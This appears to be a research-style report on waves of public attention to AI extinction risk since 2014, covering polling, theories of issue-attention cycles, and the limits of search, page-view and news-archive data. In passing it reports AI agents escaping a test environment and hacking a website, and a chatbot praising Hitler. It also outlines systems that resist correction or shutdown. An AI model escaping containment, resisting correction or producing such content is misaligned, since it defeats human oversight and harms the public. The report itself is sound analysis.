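# Waves of public attention to AI risk since 2014

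## What counts as a wave of attention, and the waves since 2014

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote on X that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" before 2030. The post had more than 150 million views within days, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will ‘Coxon Day’ save us from AI destruction?* (2026).

The warning was an old one. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) counts at least four earlier resignations or mass statements over safety at leading AI companies since 2023. In 2014, the physicist Stephen Hawking and three other scientists told readers of a British newspaper that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be humanity's worst mistake (Nerlich, 2023, *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*). Since then, public alarm about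 catastrophic AI has risen and receded several times. Comparing September 2026 with those earlier waves requires a few fixed terms, because "the public is worried about AI" can mean at least three different things.

### Attention, concern and salience

Public attention is how much people look up a subject and read, post and talk about it in a given period. Concern is how worried people say they are about a risk when surveyed. Salience is how high an issue ranks among the things people name as important without being prompted.

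A pollster asks Dana, a hypothetical bookkeeper in Ohio, whether she is concerned that AI could threaten human survival. She remembers a headline and sincerely says yes. If the pollster had asked her to name the most important problem facing the country, she would have said petrol prices. She has never searched for "AI extinction" online, and she forgets the call within days. Dana counts as concerned, but she adds nothing to the salience of AI and almost nothing to public attention.

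Many real Americans seem to be in Dana's position. At the end of September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll reported that 73% were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Six weeks later Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said that AI came last, at 1%, among the reasons for people's votes in the midterm elections (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Buchanan's figure is only a rough guide to salience, because a reason for voting is narrower than a national problem and because he called AI the bottom "option", which suggests that voters picked from a list. Still, the gap between the two figures is about what one would expect if much of the electorate were like Dana.

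Voters can have views on a subject they would never raise themselves. In the same elections, 41 local ballot contests concerned data centres, the large computing sites on which AI runs, and the side opposing development won 40 of them. The Cato Institute noted in *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, so the tally is less national than it sounds.

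The way pollsters measure salience is another reason not to read too much into a low rank. They usually ask an open question about the "most important problem" facing the country. The political scientist Wlezien (2003) argued in *On the Salience of Political Issues* that the answers mix importance, *I*, with problem status, *P*. Importance is the weight a person gives to an issue, and problem status is the distance between what the person wants and what the person is getting. In his account, people name the issue with the highest *I × P*, which measures how important a problem it is to them.

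In an invented example, AI has an importance of 5 and a problem status of 6 for Dana, which multiply to 30. Petrol has 8 and 4, which multiply to 32, so she says petrol. If petrol gets cheaper and its problem status drops to 3, its product falls to 24, and Dana will name AI even though her opinion of AI hasn't changed. An issue can also disappear from the answers only because another issue got worse.

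Americans grew more worried about prices in 2026. Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) found that 74% were very concerned about petrol and energy prices in early October, up from 43% in January, before the military conflict with Iran. Half were very concerned about AI's role in the economy, fewer than for food, healthcare or housing costs. Inflation had been the top issue for four years, and the share of Americans naming it reached a new high that same month in YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026). The politics site Good Authority notes that an economic crisis or a pandemic might take immigration off voters' minds for a while without easing their worry about it. So AI's low rank in the autumn of 2026 is weak evidence that people had stopped worrying about it.

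### What people mean by "AI risk"

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In the usual version, companies build systems more capable than any person, the systems pursue aims nobody intended, and people can no longer correct them or switch them off. Nerlich quotes Hawking as saying that the real risk "isn't malice but competence", meaning that a very capable system with the wrong goal would be very good at reaching it. According to the Los Angeles Times column, some researchers think this could happen soon, partly because companies want AI systems to take over the work of building the next ones, and engineers already understand little of what happens inside current systems.

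Newspapers and pollsters mostly use "AI risk" to mean more familiar harms than extinction, such as lost jobs, deepfakes (fabricated pictures, voices or video of real people) and chatbots that harm children. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported that 27% of American workers worried that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points from a year before. In 2024 the World Economic Forum named AI-powered misinformation the greatest short-term threat to the world, but the Cato Institute notes that the feared disruption of elections did not happen. Someone can have any or all of these worries and either share the fear of extinction or think it absurd.

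Treating every mention of "AI risk" as interest in extinction overstates that interest, perhaps badly, because the label also covers other risks. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compared news articles from before and after the chatbot's release. The share containing at least one group of words associated with danger, such as the vocabulary of warnings, rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. But the paper also notes that journalists more often wrote of "AI risks" or "AI dangers" without saying which ones. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a Swedish study, sorted articles by the kind of risk they argued about. After ChatGPT's release, the number about short-term risks, such as racial bias in police face recognition, rose most, while the number about long-term risks rose modestly. Most articles made no central argument about risk.

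Pollsters can ask about one harm at a time. Quinnipiac and CBS News, in *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), each did so in September 2026, and in both polls more people worried about humans using AI to hurt others than about AI acting on its own.

A frame is the way an account presents an issue, for example as a danger, a contest between nations or a threat to jobs. The frame can change even when the amount of attention stays the same. A journalist can write about a powerful new Chinese model in any of these ways, and readers can accept more than one frame at once. In the CBS News poll, most Americans worried that AI models would harm people of their own accord, and most also thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China.

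### The episodes since 2014

A wave here means a rise in attention well above the previous level, followed by a decline, that appears in more than one measure. The baseline is the level to which attention settles between waves. More than one measure is needed because any single one can mislead. A search index may jump because the company that compiles it changed its method, and a viral post may circulate among people who were already interested.

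| Period | Best-known trigger | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2015 | Warnings by Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk | Open letters; the founding of OpenAI |
| 2016–2021 | None | Quiet years for extinction talk outside specialist circles |
| 2022–2023 | Release of ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | Expert statement on extinction, May 2023; plans to regulate |
| 2024 | None | Decline, despite resignations at OpenAI in May |
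| Early 2025 | Chatbot from the Chinese firm DeepSeek | Talk of a race with China |
| Later 2025 | No single event | Return of public concern |
| 2026 | Coxon's resignation, 8 September | Alarm among politicians; little effect on votes in November |

Only some of the rows in the table are candidates for a wave, most obviously 2014–2015 and 2022–2023. The table includes early 2025 because the framing of AI risk changed, and later 2025 because concern changed, which is different from a change in attention. Attention clearly rose during the alarm of 2026, but determining whether it also declined requires evidence from the following months. AI's low ranking among reasons for voting doesn't settle this, because it is evidence about salience.

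The term "quiet years" also needs some care, because the press did not drop the subject. Nerlich searched a news database for English-language articles that mentioned both existential risk and AI. She found over 2,000 since 2005, with the count rising from around 2017, in the middle of the supposed lull. The rise may partly reflect wider use of both phrases, since her search would also catch an article that calls climate change an existential risk and mentions AI in passing.

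### What each kind of evidence can show

Records of searches, page views, news articles and posts show when a wave of attention began, how high it rose and how fast it fell. They are poor evidence of people's motives, because a search for "AI apocalypse" looks the same whether it comes from a frightened parent or a student writing an essay.

Case histories, which follow an episode through the news and documents of the time, are the first place to look for causes. *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream* (Garfinkle, 2026) is a small example. It relays several explanations for the spread of Coxon's post: a recent incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped a closed test environment and hacked the website Hugging Face, growing dislike of data centres, and fear for jobs. All are plausible, but a writer who already knows that a post went viral will always find something in the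 preceding months that seems to explain it, and a case history alone can't show which explanation is correct.

Surveys show who holds an opinion and, if the pollster repeats the question, whether that opinion has changed. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. Search data could not have shown that concern rose 19 points among liberals and barely changed among conservatives. But two readings three years apart don't show when the change happened, so it would be rash to attribute it to any one event.

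Experiments are the best test of cause. A researcher randomly assigns people to read either a warning or something unrelated, then asks both groups the same questions. Any difference larger than chance would produce must come from the warning. But the conditions are unrealistic, because a paid participant who reads one text from start to finish is in a different situation from someone who half-hears a story for a week while prices are rising.

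Comparisons with older fears can suggest what to expect, but little more. GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans' top concern* (2026) reports that Gallup found 46% of Americans naming terrorism as their top concern in the month after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and under 1% in August 2026. These figures show how completely a dominant worry can fade, but not how quickly. AI also differs in that the technology people fear is still changing. Theories of attention, such as the economist Anthony Downs's account of how issues pass from alarm to boredom, likewise only suggest what to look for.

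### Three checks on a proposed driver

People who write about these waves readily name causes for them, such as a film, a letter, a resignation or a chatbot. Three questions help to assess these claims. Did the supposed cause come before the rise in attention? Did attention rise for it in particular, rather than for AI in general or for another event that week? Did similar events at other times fail to produce a rise?

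In Sweden, the articles multiplied from January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT's release. Nerlich's count, however, had turned upwards about five years earlier, so ChatGPT may have sped up press interest in existential risk but can't have started it. Most of the Swedish growth was in articles that weren't about extinction, which makes it weak evidence that ChatGPT caused the fear of extinction. Searches for DeepSeek are even weaker evidence of concern about risk. It was among the most searched terms in the world in 2025, according to Tech Newsday's *AI is reshaping how people look for information*, but someone who looks up a new chatbot may only want to try it.

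The third question is the one commentators skip most often, and Coxon's post shows why it matters. If a safety researcher's resignation were enough to set off a wave, one should have started in May 2024, when Jan Leike left OpenAI and publicly complained that safety had come second to products. His post got 6.1 million views, according to Lichtenberg. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", and his post got about 1 million views in 48 hours. Coxon's passed 100 million within days. The periods don't match exactly, and a view on X may be no more than a glance, but these problems are unlikely to explain a gap of sixteen times or more.

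So a resignation with a dire warning is not sufficient, and something else about September 2026, or about that particular post, must have made the difference. Lichtenberg's main candidate is the backlash against data centres, which became a majority view in February and March 2026. The timing fits, but the link to fear of extinction is doubtful, because much of the anger was about electricity bills, which people can resent without fearing extinction. His other candidate is closer to luck. A post happens to become visible enough that people take its popularity as a reason to believe it. This is very hard to test with only one post of this size to study.

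Even a driver that passes all three checks may do so by coincidence, because there have been only a handful of waves since 2014 and many things happened just before each one.

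## Theories of how public attention rises and falls

There have been few waves of AI alarm to compare, so it helps to borrow ideas from subjects with a longer record. The best known is the issue-attention cycle, which the economist Anthony Downs proposed when he wondered how long Americans' sudden anxiety about pollution would last. *Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972) argues that the public's sense of crisis mostly doesn't track real conditions. People become interested in a problem and then bored with it, while the problem itself may hardly change.

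### Downs's five stages

1. **Pre-problem.** A bad condition exists and some experts are already alarmed, but most people haven't noticed.
2. **Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.** Dramatic events, such as the riots in American cities from 1965 to 1967, alarm the public. People are also confident that society can fix the problem soon.
3. **Realising the cost.** People learn that a solution would require money and sacrifice, and that the problem comes partly from arrangements they like. Cars cause smog, for instance, but millions of people want to drive.
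4. **Gradual decline.** Some people get discouraged, others avoid a thought they find threatening, and others get bored. By then another issue is usually entering its second stage.
5. **Post-problem.** The issue sits in limbo, with occasional returns of interest.

The third stage is what makes this a theory. Without it, Downs would be saying little more than that what goes up comes down.

Downs also claimed that attention to an issue doesn't fall all the way back after a wave, which in this report's terms means the baseline rises each time. During the second stage governments create agencies and programmes that usually outlast the public's interest, as the Office of Economic Opportunity survived the "War on Poverty" that produced it. An old problem can also become linked to a new one. For these reasons, Downs wrote, issues that have been through the cycle "almost always" get more attention,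 public effort and general concern than issues the public hasn't yet discovered.

A wave of public attention can leave organizations behind. OpenAI was founded during the first wave of attention to AI risk and outlasted it. Seven years after its founding, it released ChatGPT, which preceded the second wave.

### Does AI risk meet his conditions?

Downs didn't expect every problem to go through the cycle. Those that do generally have three features, at least "to some degree".

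The first is that most people suffer from the problem much less than a minority does. Downs put that minority at usually under 15% of the population, which leaves everyone else without a daily reminder. Extinction is an odd fit, because nobody has suffered from it yet and everybody would if it happened. The lack of a daily reminder suggests that attention will fade quickly, and journalists have no victims to go back to, as they do with poverty. If AI put a fifth of workers out of a job, Downs's reasoning implies that attention to AI would last, though it would probably focus on jobs rather than extinction.

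The second feature is that the arrangements that cause the problem benefit a majority or a powerful minority. AI fits this well because AI companies and their investors profit from faster development, many people like using chatbots, and most Americans told CBS News that their country must develop AI faster than China. Slowing AI down would require all of these groups to give something up.

Simonpoli (2023) raises a complication about blame in a student guide to Downs. She argues that racism has no small group of villains, whereas people can press the fossil fuel industry over climate change without antagonising most of society. AI is more like climate change, since a handful of companies build the leading systems. Opposing a nearby data centre is even easier for a voter, which may be part of why opponents won nearly all of the local ballot contests in 2026.

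The third feature is that the problem isn't exciting, or has stopped being exciting. Downs had in mind the excitement of watching events on television. Americans cared about the causes of riots while television showed riots every night, and their interest fell sharply once the riots or the broadcasts stopped. AI risk fits this feature, even though machines that wipe out humanity are common in films, because there is no real extinction to show. Warnings that AI could kill everyone sound much alike, so another one is hardly news unless something has happened since the last.

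Marisa Porto, who teaches journalism at the University of North Carolina, says in Straight Arrow News' *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening* that AI companies constantly introduce models and products that generate coverage, but that follow-up is missing. These launches give reporters regular reasons to return to AI, but not necessarily to its dangers.

AI risk clearly meets the second condition, meets the first in an unusual way, and meets the third only when no incident is in the news. If that is right, Downs's reasoning suggests short waves of attention that recur whenever a new incident makes the issue dramatic again, rather than a single long decline.

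He assumed that conditions were usually far worse before the public noticed a problem than afterwards, which fits AI poorly. Any danger from AI presumably grows as the systems become more capable, so the problem could get worse while public attention is low.

### How Downs has fared in tests

Downs used the environment as his own example, and the evidence there for his theory is mixed. Resources' *Environment an Enduring Concern* reviewed American polls from 1976 and 1977, after several years in which the environment had received little prominent coverage. When asked to name the country's biggest problem, few people said the environment, and most said the cost of living or unemployment. Pollsters who asked about the environment directly found strong and even increasing concern, although almost six in ten people thought the country was making progress against pollution.

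In 1970, President Nixon predicted that pollution might become Americans' major concern of the decade. Mitchell's *The Public Speaks Again* reported that the environment had become a lasting concern but not the main one. Later evidence looks similar. Dunlap and Scarce's *Environmental problems and protection* (1991) found that public support for environmental protection had risen substantially in the preceding years. But Resources' *Public Opinion on the Environment* reported that in January 1996 only 12% of Americans listed air and water pollution among their top concerns, about the same as throughout the 1990s.

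Downs's claim about a higher baseline combines concern and attention, which diverged in his own example. Concern stayed high and later rose, while few people named the issue unprompted. A poll showing that more people worry about AI than ten years ago would therefore not show that the baseline of attention had risen.

*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested the part of the claim about public effort by coding 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. The 1970s accounted for 67% of all activity on the environment. Natural resources was the least concentrated area, with 29% of activity in its peak decade. A peak decade is weaker evidence of a cycle than it sounds, because any uneven distribution across the five decades would have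 one.

Their test of the baseline is more informative. For areas that peaked in the 1940s or 1960s, and so had data on both sides, they reported that activity averaged 66% more after the peak than before it. But their decades differ in length. The "1930s" begin in March 1933, and the "1970s" run to the middle of 1982. Dividing their published counts by the years covered gives a less tidy result:

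| Policy area | Peak decade | Events per year before the peak | Events per year after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | 1940s | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| International affairs | 1940s | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Welfare | 1960s | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Transport | 1960s | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Housing | 1940s | 2.3 | 1.5 |

They also count education in favour of Downs, but it peaks in the 1970s in their table, so there is no later decade to compare. A higher baseline in three of the five areas gives Downs some support, but not enough for his claim of "almost always".

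Peters and Hogwood also compared these peaks with answers to Gallup's question about the most important problem. Government activity and public concern peaked in the same decade in seven of twelve areas, and government activity peaked a decade later in four. If AI follows the pattern of those four, officials may be busiest just as the public is losing interest. They added that Downs's cycle wasn't meant for crises such as wars, since nobody would expect the Second World War to fade as an issue because people got bored. A large disaster caused by AI would presumably count as such a crisis.

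Coverage of Covid-19 is another reason to doubt that the stages are universal. *Media Systems and Attention Cycles* (2022) found that American coverage peaked later than Chinese coverage and then stayed high, while Chinese coverage varied more. *Risk Communication in Asian Countries* (2020) applied the cycle to Twitter posts, but noted that some issues don't follow the five stages. Later critics have also complained that Downs proposed too many stages and neglected how linked issues can raise or suppress attention to one another.

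The bigger problem is that the scheme is too easy to apply. Ahmed (2026), in *Threat Amplified, Blame Restrained*, collected English-language headlines about a measles outbreak in Bangladesh and found 32 in March, 160 in April, 172 in May and 32 in June. He concluded that the pattern followed Downs's cycle, though he acknowledges that part of the June fall came from incomplete archiving. He also matched Downs's third stage to headlines that grew more alarming as deaths mounted, but Downs used that stage to describe the discovery that solving the problem would be expensive.

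Downs's theory is hard to refute, and explains little when it fits, because almost any rise and fall can be made to fit it. The stages can last any length of time. If interest returns, that counts as a recurrence in the fifth stage, and if it never fades, the issue can be said to have failed one of the three conditions. Peters and Hogwood point out that Downs was also vague about the theory's scope. He wrote in one place of "most key domestic problems" and in another that not all major problems go through the cycle.

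### Cycles proposed for AI itself

The closest equivalents for AI describe cycles of hype. Felix Simon, who researches news and AI, proposed one in 2023, which Straight Arrow News summarises. A new technology inspires wild expectations, and journalists present it as leading to either utopia or dystopia. After some months, more nuanced coverage appears and interest cools. In this account, alarm and excitement are both part of the hype, so they should fade together. It doesn't include Downs's third stage, in which people recognise the cost of a solution.

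A chart in Columbia Journalism Review suggests that ChatGPT's launch alone was not enough to set off such a bubble. Online news sites began covering ChatGPT heavily about two months after its release, around the time that Microsoft put a chatbot into its search engine and Google announced a competitor.

Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype*, found that three leading American dailies were mostly cautious in tone and wrote more about AI's everyday uses and current effects than about speculative futures. This is a reason to doubt that the more serious newspapers hype AI. If that holds more widely, routine reporting on AI won't do much to keep extinction in readers' minds between incidents.

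*The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (Chauvet, 2018) proposes a much slower cycle, in which dramatic successes give way to philosophical criticism and unexpected difficulties roughly every thirty years from 1958. In this theory, the technology drives the mood. The pattern suggested that disappointment would follow 2018, but ChatGPT was released in 2022.

Some evidence suggests that AI coverage follows real conditions, contrary to what Downs would expect. *Setting the AI Agenda* cites work by Nguyen, who found that the extent and focus of media attention were directly related to the spread of AI in areas such as politics, finance and healthcare. This is only a partial objection to Downs, since the spread of AI isn't the same as the danger from it.

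### Competition, amplification and decay

The sociologists Hilgartner and Bosk (1988) proposed the public arenas model, in which public attention is a scarce resource. Each arena where people discuss problems, such as a newspaper or a legislature, has a limited "carrying capacity". A front page may have room for six stories, and a seventh gets in only if another drops out. Problems that don't stay dramatic lose their places. Attention in one arena also spreads to others, as when a hearing leads to articles that lead to more hearings.

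In its account of the model, Big Think notes that most problems never get wide public attention. Geels and Penna, quoted in *Celebrity status*, describe a middle rank of problems that get some attention because professionals and activists keep raising them. The risk of extinction from AI seems to have been in that rank between 2016 and 2021.

Downs argues that people tire of an issue because of what they learn about it. In the arenas model, a war can push AI off the front page even if nobody has learned anything new about AI. The model also predicts that the definition of a problem will change over time as people promoting different definitions compete. "AI risk" could stay in the news for years while its meaning moved from extinction to jobs, then to China, and back.

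The social amplification of risk is a theory of how warnings change on their way to the public. Scientists, officials, journalists and friends can each strengthen or weaken a warning as they pass it on. People also treat some events as signs of a wider danger, and their reaction can lead to distrust of a whole industry or demands for new laws. A small incident can therefore cause a huge response, while a serious one passes unnoticed. This may help explain why Coxon's resignation had an effect that Leike's did not, if more influential people relayed the news of Coxon's or if the Hugging Face hack had made it look like part of a pattern.

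The same process can also reduce attention to a warning. *Setting the AI Agenda* summarises work by Dandurand and colleagues, who described a "freezing out" of controversies about AI in Canada. They argued that it was mainly meant to promote the country's AI industry as a national imperative.

A media storm is a sudden burst of coverage in which each story prompts more. Once one outlet has led with a story, editors elsewhere worry about missing it, and reporters start to notice related events they would have ignored a month before. Charlie Warzel of *The Atlantic* told Straight Arrow News about a "swarming effect" among journalists, who feel that the whole world is discussing a subject because their own social media feeds are. The theory's distinctive prediction is that minor stories, such as the resignation of an obscure safety researcher, should make the news during a storm but not a few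 months earlier or later.

According to the finite pool of worry theory, people have a limited capacity for concern as well as attention, so more worry about one risk leaves less for the others. If so, Dana, the bookkeeper, would become less afraid of AI as petrol prices rose. Polls from the 1970s count against a strong version of the theory, because Americans became more concerned about the environment even while they were preoccupied with prices and jobs. Perhaps the limit is on how many problems people think about at once. National averages can't settle the matter, however, because the people worrying about prices may not have been the people worrying about pollution.

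The simplest account says that attention decays by itself, as novelty wears off. If a measure of attention has a baseline *B*, a peak *P* and a half-life *h*, its level at a time *t* after the peak is

*A(t) = B + (P − B) × 2^(−t/h)*

Suppose searches peak at 100, and the excess over a baseline of 10 has a half-life of one week. Searches fall to 55 after one week, 32.5 after two and about 16 after four. This decline doesn't require people to consider the cost of regulation or a war to draw their attention away. In 2019 Lorenz-Spreen and others added that collective attention has been speeding up, because people produce and consume more content and so exhaust each topic sooner. If so, the half-life should be shorter in 2026 than in 2023.

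Several of these accounts could be true at once. For example, a media storm could start a wave, decay could shrink it, and a price rise could end it.

### Predictions that evidence could refute

- **Rising baseline (Downs).** Attention to extinction from AI settles at a higher level after each wave. A return to the level before the wave would refute this. The fairest measure is extinction's share of all attention to AI, since growing interest in AI would lift the raw numbers anyway.
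- **Cost before decline (Downs).** Talk about what regulation would cost rises before attention falls. The prediction fails if attention falls first.
- **Displacement (public arenas).** Attention to AI risk falls faster in weeks with other major news. Equally fast falls in quiet weeks would count against it.
- **Messengers (social amplification).** Among equally serious incidents, those that more influential people relay get more attention. Similar attention regardless of who relayed them would be evidence against this.
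- **Minor stories (media storms).** Small incidents get more coverage just after a trigger event than similar incidents did just before it. Equal coverage would refute this.
- **Trade-offs (finite pool of worry).** When researchers interview the same people repeatedly, those whose worry about prices or war grew most become less worried about AI. If both worries grow together, the theory is in trouble.
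- **Shorter half-lives (decay).** Attention falls halfway to its baseline sooner in 2026 than it did in 2023. An equal or longer half-life would contradict the claim that attention is speeding up.

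## What searches, page views, news archives and social media record

Several of these predictions depend on how high attention rose in each wave and how quickly it fell. Web searches, encyclopedia page views and views of social media posts leave a record of people's attention, and archives keep what newspapers print. These records miss people like Dana, who worries when a pollster calls but never looks anything up. Faults in the records can also create or hide waves on a chart.

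### Google Trends

Google Trends is a free tool that charts how often people search for a word or phrase. It shows relative popularity and gives no number of searches. If *q(t)* is the number of searches for a phrase in a period *t*, and *N(t)* is the number of all Google searches in the same place and period, the phrase's share is *s(t) = q(t) / N(t)*. The chart then shows

*Trends(t) = 100 × s(t) / (the highest s on the chart)*

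A value of 100 therefore means only that the phrase was never more popular within that chart.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that searches about AI causing extinction made up 0.4 of every million searches in early 2022, 2 per million at a peak in 2023, and 40 per million in 2026. A chart ending in 2023 shows the early 2022 share as 20 and the 2023 peak as 100. A chart that runs through 2026 shows them as 1 and 5, because 2026 is now the 100. The 2023 share is the same in both cases, but the longer chart makes it look as though hardly anyone was interested that year. The Google News Initiative, which trains journalists, demonstrates the effect by widening a chart's time range, which moves the 100 to a different date.

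This makes it hard to test Downs's claim that the baseline rises after each wave. The chart gives only whole numbers, so a baseline of 1 in the example could stand for anything from 0.2 to 0.6 per million, and the baseline could double without the number changing. A better method is to chart the quiet periods separately from the peaks.

Rare searches are also hard to measure. Google works from a sample, shows 0 for phrases that very few people search for, and adds small random fluctuations to protect privacy. It warns that one-off spikes in rare searches may not reflect real activity. Phrases about AI and extinction are presumably rare in most places between waves, so the data are worst for the periods that would serve as a baseline.

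The researcher also has to choose the search phrase in advance. A count of searches for "AI risk" will include a compliance officer reading about new regulations, and a count for "will AI kill us all" will leave out a frightened person who types "AI apocalypse". Trends also doesn't record questions put to a chatbot instead of a search engine, which probably matters more in 2026 than it did in 2023. About half of American adults said in 2026 that they had used a chatbot, up nearly 50% from 2024, according to Pew figures in a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times.

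### What "more than 5,000%" means

Independent en Español's *¿Cómo sobrevivir a un apocalipsis de IA?* reported that Google searches for a phrase meaning "will AI kill us all?" rose by more than 5,000% in September 2026 from the month before, according to Google Trends. A 5,000% rise means 51 times as many searches, but Google Trends doesn't show how many searches there were. The increase could have been from 20 to 1,020 or from 20,000 to 1.02 million.

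The figure may come from a Google Trends label rather than a measurement. Google's *Find related searches* explains that Trends shows the word "Breakout" in place of a percentage when a search term grows by more than 5,000%. Someone may have seen that label and written "more than 5,000%" instead. In that case, searches could have grown 51-fold or 500-fold.

The same article reported that searches for what people need to survive rose 1,026% and that searches for water purification tablets rose more than 500%. The search for whether AI will kill everyone is clearly about AI, but these two are weak evidence of interest in it, because people also buy water tablets for storms, wars and camping trips. The figures also reached the press through the maker of a learning app, which had its own reasons to publicise a sudden interest in learning survival skills.

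### Working out a half-life

These invented weekly values from Trends are enough to work out how long attention took to fall halfway to its baseline:

| Weeks after the peak | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trends value | 100 | 68 | 48 | 36 | 30 | 25 | 21 | 20 |

The values settle at 20, so the peak is 80 above the baseline and the halfway point is 60. Searches fall from 68 to 48 during the second week. They reach 60 after falling 8 of those 20 points, which takes 0.4 of the week if the fall is steady. The half-life is 1.4 weeks, or about ten days.

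After four weeks the excess over the baseline is 10, an eighth of the original 80. That is three halvings in four weeks, or 1.33 weeks each, so the decline roughly follows the decay formula given earlier. A much longer half-life in the later weeks might have meant that new events were sustaining attention.

The half-life depends on the baseline. If searches stood at 10 before the wave and the analyst uses that figure as the baseline, the halfway point becomes 55 and the half-life becomes 1.65 weeks. Using the level before the wave also assumes that attention will eventually fall all the way back to it, which Downs denied.

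A taller peak in a later year can change the half-life only through rounding, because dividing every value by the same number doesn't move the halfway point. If a later peak is 20 times higher, the values in the table become 5, 3, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1, and the half-life comes out at one week. Someone who compared 2023 with 2026 on a single chart could wrongly conclude that attention faded unusually fast in 2023.

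### The jump of June 2025

Google searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" rose sharply on 5 June 2025, according to Google Trends. They stayed high through 1 August, then fell back the next day to the steady growth trend of the preceding months. Nobody seems to have established why searches rose and fell this way.

People who noticed the jump in searches suggested several explanations. The European Commission's consultation on its rules for high-risk AI systems seems an unlikely one, though it may have led the people it approached to read about AI risk online. The consultation opened on 6 June, a day after the jump, and closed six weeks later, about two weeks before the fall. It is also hard to believe that a technical consultation would move worldwide search figures for two months.

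Another observer saw interest in AI risk at a record high in July and credited the "MechaHitler" incident, in which Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler. He estimated that Grok accounted for about 70% of the peak and considered the Trump administration's AI plan the main alternative explanation. He also considered new Chinese rules on AI, since Chinese users who reach Google through VPNs can appear to be elsewhere, but he found almost no searches for the Chinese term. His reasoning was careful, but the number he was explaining may have been wrong. The rise had also begun a month before the Grok incident, so the incident can't have caused it, although it could have added to it.

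The shape of the curve is also suspicious. Public interest usually climbs quickly and then dwindles, as in the invented example above. Searches that jump on one day, stay high for eight weeks and collapse on another day look more like a change in how the data was collected or processed. TickerTrends' *Correcting the Signal* describes a false spike in Trends that affected many search terms at once, but the company sells corrected search data, and its undated account can't be matched to June 2025. A better test would be to check whether searches for phrases unrelated to AI, such as "garden hose risk", also jumped on 5 June. If they did, the cause was the data collection or processing.

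Until someone runs such a test, an artefact is the most likely explanation, and these searches alone don't justify counting the summer of 2025 as a wave.

### Wikipedia page views

Wikipedia's page-view figures count how often people open an article. They are absolute numbers, so a new peak doesn't shrink earlier ones. An article about existential risk from AI also has a much narrower subject than the phrase "AI risk". A person who opens the page five times can add five views, and someone who leaves after a sentence counts as much as someone who reads to the end. The figures may also fall because people have started looking things up elsewhere.

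Views of Wikipedia's article on existential risk from AI rose more than tenfold in the week of Coxon's resignation and set a record for the article, according to the report in Hindustan Times. The record is more informative than the increase, whose size depends on how many views the article had before. If the comparison goes back to 2023, the article drew more views than at the height of that year's wave. Page views don't measure how many readers became worried.

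The same report also includes a figure for book sales, which idle curiosity is less likely to inflate because buyers have to pay. Nate Soares co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. His publisher told him that he had sold more copies on the Wednesday of that week than he usually sells in a week, which is more than seven times the normal daily rate.

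### News databases

Nexis is a commercial newspaper archive, and researchers usually report how many of its articles match a search. That count can rise because the archive has added newspapers, and one agency story can count many times if many papers print it. Media Cloud and GDELT, two projects that collect online news, can report matches as a share of all the stories they have collected. Using a share adjusts for the archive's growth, but a war that fills the news will lower AI's share even if editors publish as many AI stories as before.

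On 8 June 2023, nine days after the expert statement on extinction, Nerlich searched Nexis for "existential risk" together with AI and found 2,000 or more articles. Only about 200 were in British newspapers, the earliest from 2007. The query as she wrote it out could match every article that mentioned artificial intelligence, but that would surely have produced far more than 2,000 results, so the search presumably worked as she intended. Nerlich dates the upturn to around 2017, but the description of her chart puts it after 2018, so the start of the rise is uncertain by a year or so. Because she searched in the middle of a wave, her count can't show when it peaked or how it faded.

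Keyword searches also return many articles that aren't about the subject. Xian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News*, searched for articles on large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, from January 2018 to November 2023. They found 38,199 and kept 24,827 after removing duplicates, articles in other languages and false matches. Some of the false matches were about palms, because Google had a model called PaLM. In Sweden, *Setting the AI Agenda* started with 318 opinion pieces that contained the keywords, but only 74 were about AI. One of the excluded pieces was about military research and listed AI among several fields important to defence. If writers increasingly mention AI in articles about other things, keyword counts will rise even when serious discussion doesn't.

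A news database may also include press releases. Xian and colleagues' collection has 1,921 items from PR Newswire, which distributes companies' press releases, and 128 from the New York Times. Part of any rise in the total therefore reflects how much companies were advertising AI products.

### Posts and views

Counts from social media are usually absolute numbers too, and the company that runs the site defines them. Coxon's post and another by an Anthropic colleague together drew hundreds of millions of views, according to Hindustan Times. The site's software chooses which posts to show people, so a view may reflect the software's choice more than the reader's. X, then called Twitter, began showing view counts on posts only in late 2022, so there is no comparable public figure for Elon Musk's warnings in 2014.

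Another approach is to count how often a subject reaches a site's front page, where space is limited. Gizmodo (2025) reported an analysis of nearly 25,000 items that reached the top ten on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. In the first quarter of 2019, 39 were about AI, compared with 337 in just the first half of the third quarter of 2025, about 17 times the earlier rate. The number rose very sharply around the release of ChatGPT.

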